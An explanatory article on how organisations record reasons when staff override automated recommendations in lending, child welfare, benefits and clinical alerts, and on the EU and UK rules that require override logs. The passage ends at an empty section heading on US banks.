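# Recorded Reasons for Human Overrides of Automated Decisions, and How Audit Samples Check Them

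## What is an override, and what goes into the record of one?

Many organisations use software to propose decisions about people and accounts. For example, a bank scores a credit card application, and a child-welfare agency rates the risk to a family's children. The output of such a rule, score or model is an automated recommendation if it will stand as the decision unless a person changes it. Changing the recommendation is an override, and letting it stand is an acceptance. The rationale is the reason the person records for either choice, as a code picked from a list, free text, or both.

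The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that a person reviewed. The denominator matters when comparing organisations. A bank that sends only borderline applications to its staff will probably have a higher override rate than one that sends every application, even if the staff at both banks are equally careful.

### How a recommendation reaches a reviewer

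A manual for bank examiners from the FDIC (2024), the US agency that insures bank deposits, describes how credit scoring works. Its chapter on scoring dates from March 2007. A modeller takes a sample of past applicants, normally at least 1,000 with good accounts, 1,000 with bad accounts and about 750 who were rejected, and looks for facts that separate the good accounts from the bad, such as earlier credit performance or time at the present address. Each answer on a new application then earns points, which add up to a score. The bank refuses applicants who score below a cut-off and approves the rest. Some banks also have staff use their judgement on applications that score within a set band.

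Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two positions a reviewer can hold, based on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. At a "gate", no decision takes effect until the reviewer signs off. At a "switch", the system's output takes effect by default, but the reviewer can stop or change it, as when a computer gives a human a limited time to veto its action.

At a gate, accepting an output is an act that helps cause the decision, however routine the sign-off has become. At a switch, a reviewer who studied the case for ten minutes and agreed produces the same outcome as one who never opened it. Baum and Laux still see value in watching without intervening, because the watcher would have stopped a defective output. But an auditor can tell whether a reviewer was watching only if the system logs who looked at what.

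### Types and directions of override

An override can change a system's inputs or its outputs. The European Banking Authority (EBA) makes this distinction in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment defaulted exposures* (2017), which apply to banks that estimate for themselves how likely their borrowers are to default and how much the bank would then lose. Under the guidelines, human judgement may enter through the model's own qualitative variables, through overrides of inputs, or through overrides of outputs. Suppose an analyst is rating a company. Filling in the model's field for management quality is not an override. Removing a one-off gain from the reported profit before the model runs is an input override. Leaving the figures alone and moving the company up one grade afterwards is an output override.

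Input overrides are easier to miss than output overrides. When an analyst changes an input before the model's last run, the output matches the analyst's decision, so a log that compares only the last output with the final decision will record the case as an acceptance. The log has to keep the original input as well.

Overrides also differ in direction. In lending, a low-side override accepts a risk that the system would reject, and a high-side override rejects one that the system would accept, according to the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management. The names make sense where a high score means a good risk, because a low-side override then approves somebody who scored below the cut-off. Outside credit, "lenient" and "severe" are plainer terms. Probation officers in one Californian county call a downward change an "underride", a term used in the San Luis Obispo County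 Probation Department's *LS/CMI General/Override Procedure* (2019). The LS/CMI is a questionnaire that scores the risk of reoffending.

Organisations rarely treat overrides in the two directions alike. The EBA tells banks to limit the size of overrides that lower an estimate of risk and to set no limit on conservative ones, which raise it. This suits a supervisor worried that banks will understate their losses. Applicants have the opposite worry, because a conservative override can deny them a loan they would have received on the score alone.

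California's child-welfare agencies use a risk tool from a family of assessments called Structured Decision Making (SDM). When a worker first assesses a household, the worker may raise the scored risk level by one step but not lower it. At reassessment, at least six months later, the worker may move it one step either way.

The same tool separates overrides by who made the judgement. A policy override applies when one of four conditions that the agency chose in advance is present, and it raises the level to "very high" whatever the score. A discretionary override rests on the worker's belief that the score is too low, perhaps because the worker knows something that the questions do not cover. Both need a supervisor's approval, but SDM requires a written description of the reasons for a discretionary override. This is sensible, because the worker has to argue for that kind of override rather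 than just establish that a listed condition is present.

The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed common format for work that people and AI agents share, records whether a reviewer kept the intent of the agent's output. A refining override keeps the decision but changes how the agent carried it out, as when a reviewer softens a letter to a long-standing customer, while a substituting override replaces the decision. Frequent refinements suggest that the agent carries out its decisions poorly, and frequent substitutions suggest that its judgement is poor. An organisation that counts the two together could mistake one problem for the other.

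### The fields of a usable record

The FDIC points out that when a bank overrides a cut-off score, it uses information that the scoring system does not include. The record has to state that information because it cannot be recovered from the score.

Published lists of fields overlap a good deal, though they serve different purposes. *CHAP* records the original output, the change, the result, the reviewer, the rationale, tags, references to policy and the time. The EBA asks for the size of the override, its rationale, its date, and the names of the people who performed and approved it. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for checking AI systems against the EU's AI Act, checks for the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. It also treats a log as deficient if nobody can link it to a version of the system and so reproduce the result.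 The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), which is for Australian government agencies, adds a history of who created, changed and viewed a document and who made the final decision, along with the decision-maker's reasoning where the law allows discretion. Legal duties to keep such records vary by sector and country.

The table combines these lists. Its last column shows one record from an invented benefits office, where software checks claims against income limits and a caseworker must sign off on each result.

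| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A reference that leads to the full file | Claim 04417 |
| System version | The rules or model in force at that moment | Income rules, version 7.2 |
| Recommendation shown | The output as the reviewer saw it | Stop payment: monthly income of €2,310 exceeds the limit of €1,400 |
| Information seen | What the reviewer opened before deciding | Claim form, payroll feed, payslip, bank statement |
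| Final decision | What the office will do instead | Continue payment at the current rate |
| Reviewer | The person who decided | Caseworker 118 |
| Time | When the reviewer opened and decided the case | 14 September 2026, 10:42 to 10:51 |
| Reason code | A choice from a fixed list | Source data wrong |
| Free text | The facts, and how they lead to the decision | "The payroll feed counts the August wage twice. The claimant received one payment of €1,155, which is under the limit. I will ask the employer to correct the feed by 28 September." |
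| Evidence relied on | The documents that support the free text | Payslip of 31 August; bank statement for August |
| Approver | A second person, where the rules require one | Team leader 12, 14 September 2026, 14:05 |

This is a lenient override of an output. If the caseworker had corrected the wage and run the rules again, the software would have recommended continued payment, and the office would have had an input override to record instead.

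The record needs separate fields for the information the reviewer saw and the evidence they relied on. Reviewers usually see more than they rely on, and comparing the two fields can reveal problems, such as a caseworker citing a payslip they never opened. The record should also store the recommendation as it stood on the day, because rules change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says that agencies sometimes have to process backdated decisions under an earlier version of the rules, and that users should not be able to alter the audit trail afterwards.

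The record of the final decision also needs more detail than the word "rejected". *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on doctors who override clinical AI, proposes three buttons (accept, modify, reject) and insists on recording what the clinician did instead. For a modified prescription, that means the new drug, dose, route and frequency. If the clinician rejects the advice without modifying it, the system should link the rejection to whatever the clinician next did for the same patient.

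The paper cautions against long forms, however. On a platform that issues dozens of recommendations an hour, it considers even ten seconds of structured input intolerable, so it relies on one or two clicks. That limit would rule out the free text in the table. A code such as "source data wrong" is quick to enter and easy to count, but it doesn't show an auditor which data was wrong or how the caseworker knew. The EBA recommends a predefined list of justifications wherever possible, which helps only if the codes on it are reasons. At the San Luis Obispo County Probation Department, the supervisor who approves a change picks an entry such as "Override High to Low", which gives the direction of the change but not the reason for it. The reason goes into the supervisor's comment, while the officer's argument stays in the email that requested the change. If the supervisor refuses, the department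 directs that the reasons go into a reply to that email. Anyone who studies only the flagged overrides will therefore miss the refused requests.

Rationale completeness is the degree to which a rationale contains the elements that the organisation's standard requires, so an auditor's grade depends on what that standard includes. Follow-through is a separate matter. It is whether somebody carried out the action that the rationale promised, which in the caseworker's rationale was to contact the employer.

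### Ohio's child-welfare form

Ohio's child-welfare agencies record family assessments in a statewide case system, whose help pages describe a form that requires some of these fields. The system calculates a risk level from the worker's answers. On the Ohio SACWIS's *Policy Override (family assessment) screen*, the worker can view the risk level but not edit it, and chooses "Yes" or "No" to an override.

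Answering "Yes" sets the final level to "Intensive", the highest on the scale. The worker must then tick at least one reason and describe the reasons in a text field of up to 2,000 characters. Nobody can approve the assessment until both are done. Another field, apparently for changes outside the mandatory list, lets the worker choose a level one step above or below the calculated one. The worker can change the ticked reasons and the description until the assessment is approved, when the screen locks.

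"No" disables the other fields, and according to Ohio SACWIS the calculated level becomes final. An acceptance therefore leaves no rationale on this screen.

The block on approval ensures that the text field is not empty, but the approver has to judge whether the text amounts to a reason. The approver may be in a hurry, because the Ohio Administrative Code's *PCSA requirements for completing the family assessment* (2026) gives agencies sixty days from screening in a referral to record and approve the assessment. That rule has been in force since 15 August 2026 and has no provision on overrides. The help pages are undated and cite the rule under a different number, so the current screen may differ in detail from the one they describe.

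### Automation bias, and oversight on paper

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, which researchers have observed in settings such as aviation. People overlook problems the system failed to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. In the benefits office, a caseworker might miss an unpaid supplement because the software raised no alert, or stop a payment on the software's advice even though the payslip in the file shows that the wage was counted twice.

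Measuring the second form takes care, because a person who agrees with a wrong recommendation may have reached the same wrong answer alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes a stricter measure from an earlier review, which counts the cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. This measure requires a judgement made before the recommendation appeared. The record in the table has no field for that earlier judgement, so it would show such a case as an ordinary acceptance.

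Nominal oversight is human review that exists on paper but does not depend on the merits of the case. Substantive oversight is human review that detects wrong recommendations and changes them. European data-protection guidance makes a similar distinction. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, explains that under this guidance, human involvement should be more than "a token gesture" and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Baum and Laux add that the person also needs the right information. A reviewer can meet all these preconditions and still approve every recommendation without scrutiny, so whether oversight is substantive depends on its results.

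### The benefits office in numbers

Suppose the invented office issues 20,000 automated recommendations a quarter and caseworkers review every one. They override 400 and accept 19,600, an override rate of 2%. Suppose also that 1,000 of the recommendations, or 5%, are wrong, meaning that they misapply the benefit rules to the claimant's true circumstances, but the office does not know which ones or how many.

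Even if every override corrected a wrong recommendation, the caseworkers still accepted 600 wrong ones, about 3.1% of the 19,600 acceptances. If they had instead chosen their 400 overrides at random, they would have corrected about 20 wrong recommendations and accepted about 980. The override rate is 2% in both cases. To find out which case is closer to what happened, the office would have to examine the decisions themselves, including some of the 19,600 accepted recommendations.

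## Why ask for a reason every time?

Explaining overrides takes staff time, and the benefits office could count its 400 overrides without explanations, so the explanations need to be useful in other ways. A written reason can help the affected person contest the decision, expose faults in the software, restrain arbitrary or discriminatory choices by staff, and show a later auditor what the reviewer weighed. The same record may not serve all four purposes. For example, a two-word comment can be enough to reveal a software fault, but it gives a claimant little to use in an appeal.

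### Contesting a decision

When a letter gives only a result, the recipient has to guess what to dispute. A reason gives the facts and how they led to the result, so the recipient can challenge either one. Suppose a caseworker overrides a recommendation to continue a payment and writes: "The claimant's partner moved in on 1 August, and the partner's wage takes the household over the limit." The claimant can now produce the partner's lease at another address, or argue that the rules ignore a partner's wage in the first month. An appeal body can check both points against the file.

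To be useful, the stated reason has to cover the earlier steps that led to the decision. Some banks use a credit score to sort applicants into groups and hold low scorers to stricter standards. Such a bank might refuse a low scorer for exceeding a debt limit that high scorers do not face. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks. Under its handbook *Fair Lending* (2023), OCC examiners check that the refusal notice also explains why the applicant's score was too low for the group with easier standards. An applicant who read only about the debt limit might pay off a loan when the real problem was an error in their credit history.

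### Finding faults in the software

Reviewers often have facts that the software lacks, so a repeated complaint may point to a fault in the software. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where software shows clinicians an alert when a patient's data meet the conditions of a rule. Unlike the benefits office's recommendations, an alert has no effect on the patient unless the clinician acts on it. Clinicians can override an alert and type a comment. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student noticed that some of these comments were angry, and several of those turned out to be right.

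In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues tested whether such comments could be used to identify faulty rules systematically. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them received ten or more comments, 36,369 in all. One researcher read 4,868 comments, up to 50 chosen at random for each rule, and compared them with patients' charts and the rule's logic. The researcher called a rule "broken" if at least one alert had fired contrary to the rule's stated logic. A rule that was not broken "could be improved" if its logic had at least once left out an important fact in the patient's chart. A second researcher checked the findings for each rule, and the two settled disagreements by discussion.

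Of the 120 rules examined, they classified 62 as broken, 13 as improvable and 45 as not broken. The 75 broken or improvable rules were 62.5% of those examined and 26.6% of the 282 rules.

The comments often helped locate the fault. One rule was meant to warn about low or missing potassium results in patients on the heart drug digoxin. Clinicians objected that the patient's potassium was normal, and the researchers found that the alert also fired when the result field contained text such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the hospital group corrected the logic, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol under a class the rule left out.

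A rule counted as "broken" if it produced even one bad alert, so not all of the 62 were useless. But Aaron and colleagues did not investigate the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, and a rule could have faults that no sampled comment mentioned. They therefore treat their figure as a lower bound.

They also looked for a quick way to find the faulty rules by comparing three rankings. The first used the share of a rule's alerts that drew a comment. The second, called "cranky", used the share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggested frustration. For the third, a researcher labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and trained a simple statistical classifier (Naïve Bayes) to label the rest. The area under the curve (AUC) in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one.

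| Ranking | Faulty rules in top 10 | In top 20 | In top 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of comments | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Cranky comments | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Naïve Bayes classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |
| Random order, on average | 6.25 | 12.5 | 18.75 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from 75 of the 120 rules being faulty, although the paper gives 12.3 for the top 20. Reading the content of the comments helped, but just counting them did not. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the two better methods work, because the researchers had used the comments to find the faults.

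The classifier took much more work than the word list and did little better. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so the hospital group decided to read them all. It began sending the team that maintains the rules a daily email of the previous day's comments, with the cranky ones highlighted.

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt University Medical Center used clinicians' override comments to improve alerts. Between January 2019 and June 2022, clinicians at Mass General Brigham left 393,444 override comments, on 1.8% of alerts. At one of the two organisations, a comment that a patient had "already received beta blocker" led staff to find that a list used by the alert omitted the beta blocker carvedilol. Adding the drug cut that alert's firings by 97%.

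Override counts alone are a weaker guide than recorded reasons. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that dashboards could show the rise but not explain it. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. Only interviews with clinical staff linked the rise to several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19.

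### Limiting discretion

Two applicants who give the same answers get the same credit score. If loan officers can override the score, they may make exceptions for some applicants and not for others. US fair-lending examiners therefore ask how many overrides a bank made in each direction, and why.

Suppose a bank's automated system refuses loan applicants who score below 600, and 200 applicants from group A and 200 from group B score between 580 and 599. Loan officers approve 40 of these applicants from group A and 10 from group B, so the rate of lenient overrides is 20% for group A and 5% for group B. The difference is suspicious, but group A's applicants might have had stronger cases.

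The recorded reasons allow a closer comparison. Officers gave "customer for over ten years" as the reason for 30 of the overrides in group A and 6 in group B. The examiner finds 6 refused applicants in group A and 24 in group B who had also been customers that long. All 30 of these refused applicants scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring applicant whom officers had approved in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
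|---|---|---|
| Long-standing customers in the band | 36 | 30 |
| Approved for that reason | 30 | 6 |
| Refused | 6 | 24 |
| Share approved | 83% | 20% |

Officers accepted the same reason far more often for group A, and the bank now has to explain why. The OCC prescribes this comparison for lenient overrides and the reverse comparison for severe ones. It also treats frequent use of "other" or "miscellaneous" as a warning sign, and an examiner could not have made the comparison with such codes. The August 2025 edition of the FDIC's *Fair Lending* tells examiners to be sceptical of a "gut feeling" about a customer and to ask which specific fact or event produced it.

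If group B had contained only six long-standing customers, and officers had approved every long-standing customer in both groups, they would have applied the reason evenly. The gap would then have come from the criterion itself. US lawyers call uneven application "disparate treatment" and a neutral criterion with uneven effects "disparate impact".

Changes in federal policy have made it more important to distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact, which an examiner cannot do from override counts alone. The OCC no longer examines banks for disparate impact but still looks for disparate treatment (OCC, *Bulletin 2025-16*, 2025). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main credit-discrimination regulation, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026),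 a neutral criterion adopted as a proxy for a protected characteristic still counts as intentional discrimination, and the change does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state law.

Deposit Guaranty National Bank, in Mississippi, let individual loan officers override scores on home improvement loans, and their overrides led to a federal lawsuit. The Justice Department's 1999 *Settlement Agreement* records the government's allegation that officers overrode scores to reject African-American applicants more often, and to approve them less often, than similar white applicants. The OCC had found the criteria "inconsistently applied and poorly documented". After allowing for the bank's other underwriting factors, it calculated that African-American applicants were at least three times as likely as white applicants to be rejected.

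The bank denied the allegations and said non-discriminatory reasons explained the difference. It settled without admitting liability and paid $3 million into a compensation fund. Its successor took discretion away from branch loan officers, limited the percentage of overrides and reserved policy-level overrides for a few senior managers. Better records might have supported the bank's defence, or made the pattern visible sooner.

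Federal examiners may now ask for such records less often. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted standards that focus examiners on material financial risks rather than "process and documentation concerns", according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. A bank's own auditors can still make the same comparison.

### Reconstructing the decision later

A case file shows what information the reviewer had, but not which parts the reviewer considered important. Two caseworkers might both continue a payment, one because the payroll feed was wrong and the other because the claimant seemed honest. An auditor would want to treat these decisions very differently.

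The timing of the record also matters, because a manager who has to defend a decision a year later can search the file for anything that supports it. The FDIC asks whether a bank's own compliance reviews check the reasons for a refusal against the facts that the decision-maker relied on at the time. A reason written on the day of the override gives the auditor a fixed account to check, although it may still leave out what actually influenced the reviewer.

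Reasons also help an auditor judge close calls. The FDIC accepts that two underwriters may reasonably weigh an applicant's strengths and weaknesses differently. It rejects that explanation if other files show that the bank counted the same strength for one group and ignored it for another. An auditor can spot this much more easily if each file states which strengths the underwriter counted.

### Why "every" matters

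When reviewers choose which decisions to explain, a missing reason could mean that the reviewer thought the case was obvious, was in a hurry, or had no good reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that staff had selected no reason for 1,594,313 overridden alerts, 37.7% of the total. The missing reasons alone do not show how many of those overrides were justified.

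Suppose the benefits office recorded reasons for 300 of its 400 overrides, and an auditor finds 285 of those 300 justified, or 95%. The share of all 400 that were justified could be anywhere from about 71% (285 of 400), if none of the 100 unexplained overrides were justified, to about 96% (385 of 400), if all of them were. Examining the 300 more carefully cannot narrow that range. The auditor would have to reinvestigate the other 100 from the underlying files.

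The office could instead require reasons only for cases its software picks at random. If staff answered every request, the missing reasons would not bias estimates of how often overrides are justified. But a claimant whose case was not picked would have no recorded reason to contest.

Reasons for accepting an automated decision belong in the record too. In the lending example, officers accepted the score when they refused the 24 customers in group B. Without a recorded reason, the examiner cannot tell whether an officer considered the long relationship and found it insufficient, or never asked about it. Requiring reasons only for overrides may also make staff more reluctant to override.

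### The cost of asking

The main objection is that giving reasons takes time. If the benefits office's caseworkers spent 30 seconds on a reason for each of 20,000 recommendations a quarter, the total would be about 167 hours. At five minutes each, it would be about 1,667 hours, some of which they could have spent investigating doubtful cases. Somebody also has to read the answers. Rubins and colleagues report that the team at Mass General Brigham spends an average of an hour each working day on override comments, plus up to half an hour on clinical review, and they warn that less well-staffed hospitals may struggle to do the same.

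Repeated prompts can also wear people down. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review of research on medication safety, describes a study of nurses in UK hospitals. Those who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports at a single point in time, so it does not show that the alerts caused these differences. Still, a compulsory text box on every alert would probably tire staff further, and they may fill it with meaningless text.

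Staff may also write defensively. A caseworker who expects an auditor to look for faults has an incentive to copy a phrase that passed last time and leave out doubts. The record then becomes longer and less informative. An organisation can reduce this incentive by using reasons to fix its systems as well as to judge its staff. Rubins and colleagues found that clinicians were often grateful to learn that someone read their feedback.

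These drawbacks are a good argument against requiring a long explanation for every decision, but a weaker one against requiring any reason at all. In Boston, comments averaging 25 characters were enough to uncover dozens of faulty rules. For low-stakes decisions that are easy to reverse, a short list of reason codes with optional free text seems a reasonable compromise.

However, the reason codes need to be chosen carefully. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts and picked one reason each time. The most common, chosen 283 times, was "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". The list had no code for a wrong recommendation, so clinicians who disagreed with it had to choose "other" or explain in free text. A list for the benefits office should include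 "source data wrong" and "rule does not fit this case", and "other" should require a few words of explanation.

The office should also decide in advance which decisions qualify for the short form. Asking a claimant to resend a document might qualify, while stopping a payment should require the full facts and evidence. If caseworkers could choose the form, they might give the shortest reasons for the decisions they found hardest to justify.

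## Which rules require a recorded reason?

Rules on human review can require four things: that a reviewer can override the system, that the organisation logs each override, that it records the reason, and that it analyses the outcomes of overridden cases. An organisation can meet some of these duties but not others. For example, the benefits office could give its caseworkers an override button and log all 400 uses without recording the reasons.

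Few binding rules explicitly require a recorded reason. EU law requires that people be able to override high-risk AI systems, and it requires some banks to log and analyse overrides of their risk models. Regulators ask for a reason most clearly in guidance, where they set out what they expect.

A duty to explain a decision is also different from a duty to explain an override. The benefits office could correctly tell a claimant that the household's income is over the limit without mentioning that the software had recommended continuing the payment.

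### The power to override

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as scoring people's credit or assessing who is eligible for public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that must already meet EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Some automated recommendations fall outside the Act. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers software that infers from its input how to generate an output. The benefits office's software is probably not an AI system, because it only compares a claimant's income with a limit that officials set. A model that learned from past claims to predict which payments are wrong would probably count as one.

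The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Article 14 does not require them to explain why they did or did not use these powers.

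Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 does not require the people who confirm a match to record a reason.

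The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that assigned oversight to a trainee who could not change a decision would not meet this requirement, even if the trainee kept detailed notes.

### The log

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. The article does not mention overrides or reasons.

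Its most detailed list applies only to remote biometric identification, where the log must record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. An auditor could therefore see that two named officers confirmed a match, but not why.

It is debatable whether other high-risk systems must log their reviewers' actions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that the usual technical logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk decisions. These logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors. The paper points out that many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight rather than a single bad output. It proposes recording the points where a person checked the system, any transfer of authority, and who was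 responsible for the final decision.

The wording gives some support to both sides. A sudden rise in overrides could show that a system has become dangerous, so an override seems to be an event relevant to identifying risk. But lawmakers required logs to identify the people who verify a result only for biometric systems, which suggests that they did not mean to require this everywhere. A cautious provider would log every override, but the case for a compulsory reason field is weaker. The Commission must publish guidelines on applying Articles 12, 14 and 26, which may settle the question.

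Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months could be too short for an audit or a late appeal. If a claimant challenged a decision after eight months, an agency that deleted its logs at six months would have lost part of the evidence. Since the period must suit the system's purpose, an agency whose decisions people can challenge for a year should arguably keep its logs for at least a year.

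This duty covers logs that the system generates automatically. A caseworker's typed explanation may not count, even if the software stores it in the same database. An organisation that wants to keep these explanations therefore needs its own retention rule for them. Financial institutions keep their AI logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, addresses overrides more directly. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, includes an item that all overrides "are recorded and subject to analysis". Other items are that staff's task descriptions expressly mention the power to override, and that the institution tracks measures such as how often staff use it.

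The checklist includes evidence that all decisions are "traceable to the underlying grounds and justification used", but not a reason for each override. The traceability item appears among those about making a system's decisions understandable to its users, so it probably concerns the basis of the decision in general. An institution could satisfy it by explaining the final decision well, without recording why the reviewer departed from the recommendation.

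The checklist is not binding either. The EDPS offers it to EU institutions for self-assessment and states that it is not a formal test of compliance. The checklist also does not specify when the law requires human oversight. But the data-protection regulation for EU institutions applies to any system that processes personal data, including one that uses simple rules instead of AI.

### When the AI Act's duties start

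Articles 12, 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing their wording. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. An organisation that scores credit applicants with AI therefore has no duty under these three articles yet.

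The amending regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

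Many existing systems will have more time to comply. If a lender starts using a high-risk system before the relevant date, the Act's rules will apply to that system only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model, so it could also apply to an unchanged copy that another lender buys in 2029. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

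The Commission may also limit the requirements of Articles 12 and 14 for AI in certain Annex I products if other EU safety law gives at least equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements this affects. A hospital that wants to know whether its diagnostic software must support oversight logs may have to wait for that decision.

### A reason for each override

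EU bank capital rules already apply, and they cover overrides in much more detail than the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), usually called the Capital Requirements Regulation, governs how much capital banks must hold against losses. Some banks use their own models to grade borrowers by risk, and safer grades generally require less capital. An analyst who moves a company to a safer grade can therefore reduce the capital the bank needs.

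Article 172(3) requires these banks to document when staff may override the model's inputs or outputs, and who is responsible for approving this. They must also document the overrides and the people responsible, and analyse how the overridden loans and other exposures performed, including a breakdown by person. The UK copied the regulation into its own law when it left the EU, and the article still had this wording there on 1 January 2024.

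The article does not expressly require a reason, but a supervisor could argue that a bank has not properly documented an override unless it records why the analyst made it. The EBA's guidelines remove this doubt by directing banks to document the rationale for each override.

Under the guidelines, banks should also document human judgement well enough for a third party to understand and replicate the grading, according to the Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*. A reason code alone would not be enough.

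An analyst who cannot justify an override might reach the same grade by answering the model's qualitative questions more generously. To address this, a passage of the guidelines reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) calls for banks to set clear criteria for qualitative inputs and make sure all staff apply them consistently, so that borrowers who pose similar risks get the same grade.

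The guidelines have a weaker legal status than the regulation, which is binding. But EU law requires banks and their supervisors to make every effort to follow EBA guidelines, and a national supervisor that does not intend to comply has to tell the EBA why. A supervisor that had accepted the guidelines would therefore object if a bank recorded no reasons, even though Article 172(3) does not mention them.

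The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies a similar idea outside banking. In *Human review*, part of its toolkit for auditing AI, the ICO says organisations should log when a human reviewer overrides an AI decision, "including the reasons why". This is the clearest request for a reason in any of these documents, and it applies to any type of decision.

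Another entry in the toolkit goes further and says organisations should log human review decisions, including any challenge or override and the considerations behind the reviewer's final decision. Read literally, this covers acceptances too. If the benefits office used AI, it would record 400 reasons a quarter under the EBA's approach, and what caseworkers considered in all 20,000 cases under the ICO's. The ICO does not say how long each record should be, so the office could probably use short codes for routine acceptances.

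The ICO presents both logs as "ways to meet our expectations", so an organisation does not break the law merely by lacking one. But the ICO warns that a review that is not meaningful may breach the UK GDPR, the country's main data-protection law. The UK GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, and without a log, an organisation would have little evidence that its staff had properly considered each case.

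### Analysing the results

A recorded reason can be complete but wrong. Suppose an analyst moves a company to a safer grade because its parent "will support it in a crisis", and the parent then lets it fail. The bank can learn from this only if it compares its overrides with what happened later, as Article 172(3) requires.

Under the EBA's guidelines, banks should regularly monitor how many overrides their staff make and how staff justify them, and should set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model. If staff exceed that rate, the bank should act, and if there are many overrides, it should improve the model. Banks should also compare each model's performance before and after overrides. If overrides have made the estimates significantly worse, the bank should correct how staff use overrides.

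Suppose analysts move 2,000 companies from a grade with an expected default rate of 4% a year to one with an expected rate of 2%. Over the next year, 60 of the companies, or 3%, default. The analysts were right that these companies were safer than the model estimated, but they moved them too far. In a question to the EBA, a bank described this pattern, with actual defaults between the two estimates, as a distortion that the override process had introduced.

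The breakdown by person is harder to interpret, because an analyst can have twice the average number of defaults without being careless. The average in this example was three. If every analyst's companies had the same 3% risk and defaults were independent, each analyst would have about an 8% chance of six or more. Among 20 analysts, one or two would probably reach that number by luck.

Recorded reasons help here because they let the bank group the same overrides by reason. If 400 of the 2,000 overrides relied on support from a parent company, and 24 of those 400 companies defaulted, the default rate for that reason was 6%. The bank would then have good grounds to stop accepting that reason, whichever analysts had used it.

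This analysis misses companies that the bank refused to lend to, because they have no loan performance to measure. If an analyst moved a sound company to a riskier grade and the bank then turned it down, the mistake would not appear in the default figures. The reasons for severe overrides therefore need to be checked separately against the facts in the file.

Poor records can also cost a bank money. In its answer to the same bank, the EBA says that banks should account for past overrides when they match each grade to its long-run default rate. If a bank no longer has usable records of the grades that resulted from past overrides, it should adjust its estimates where possible and add a margin for the uncertainty. A larger margin generally requires the bank to hold more capital.

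### The change for US banks

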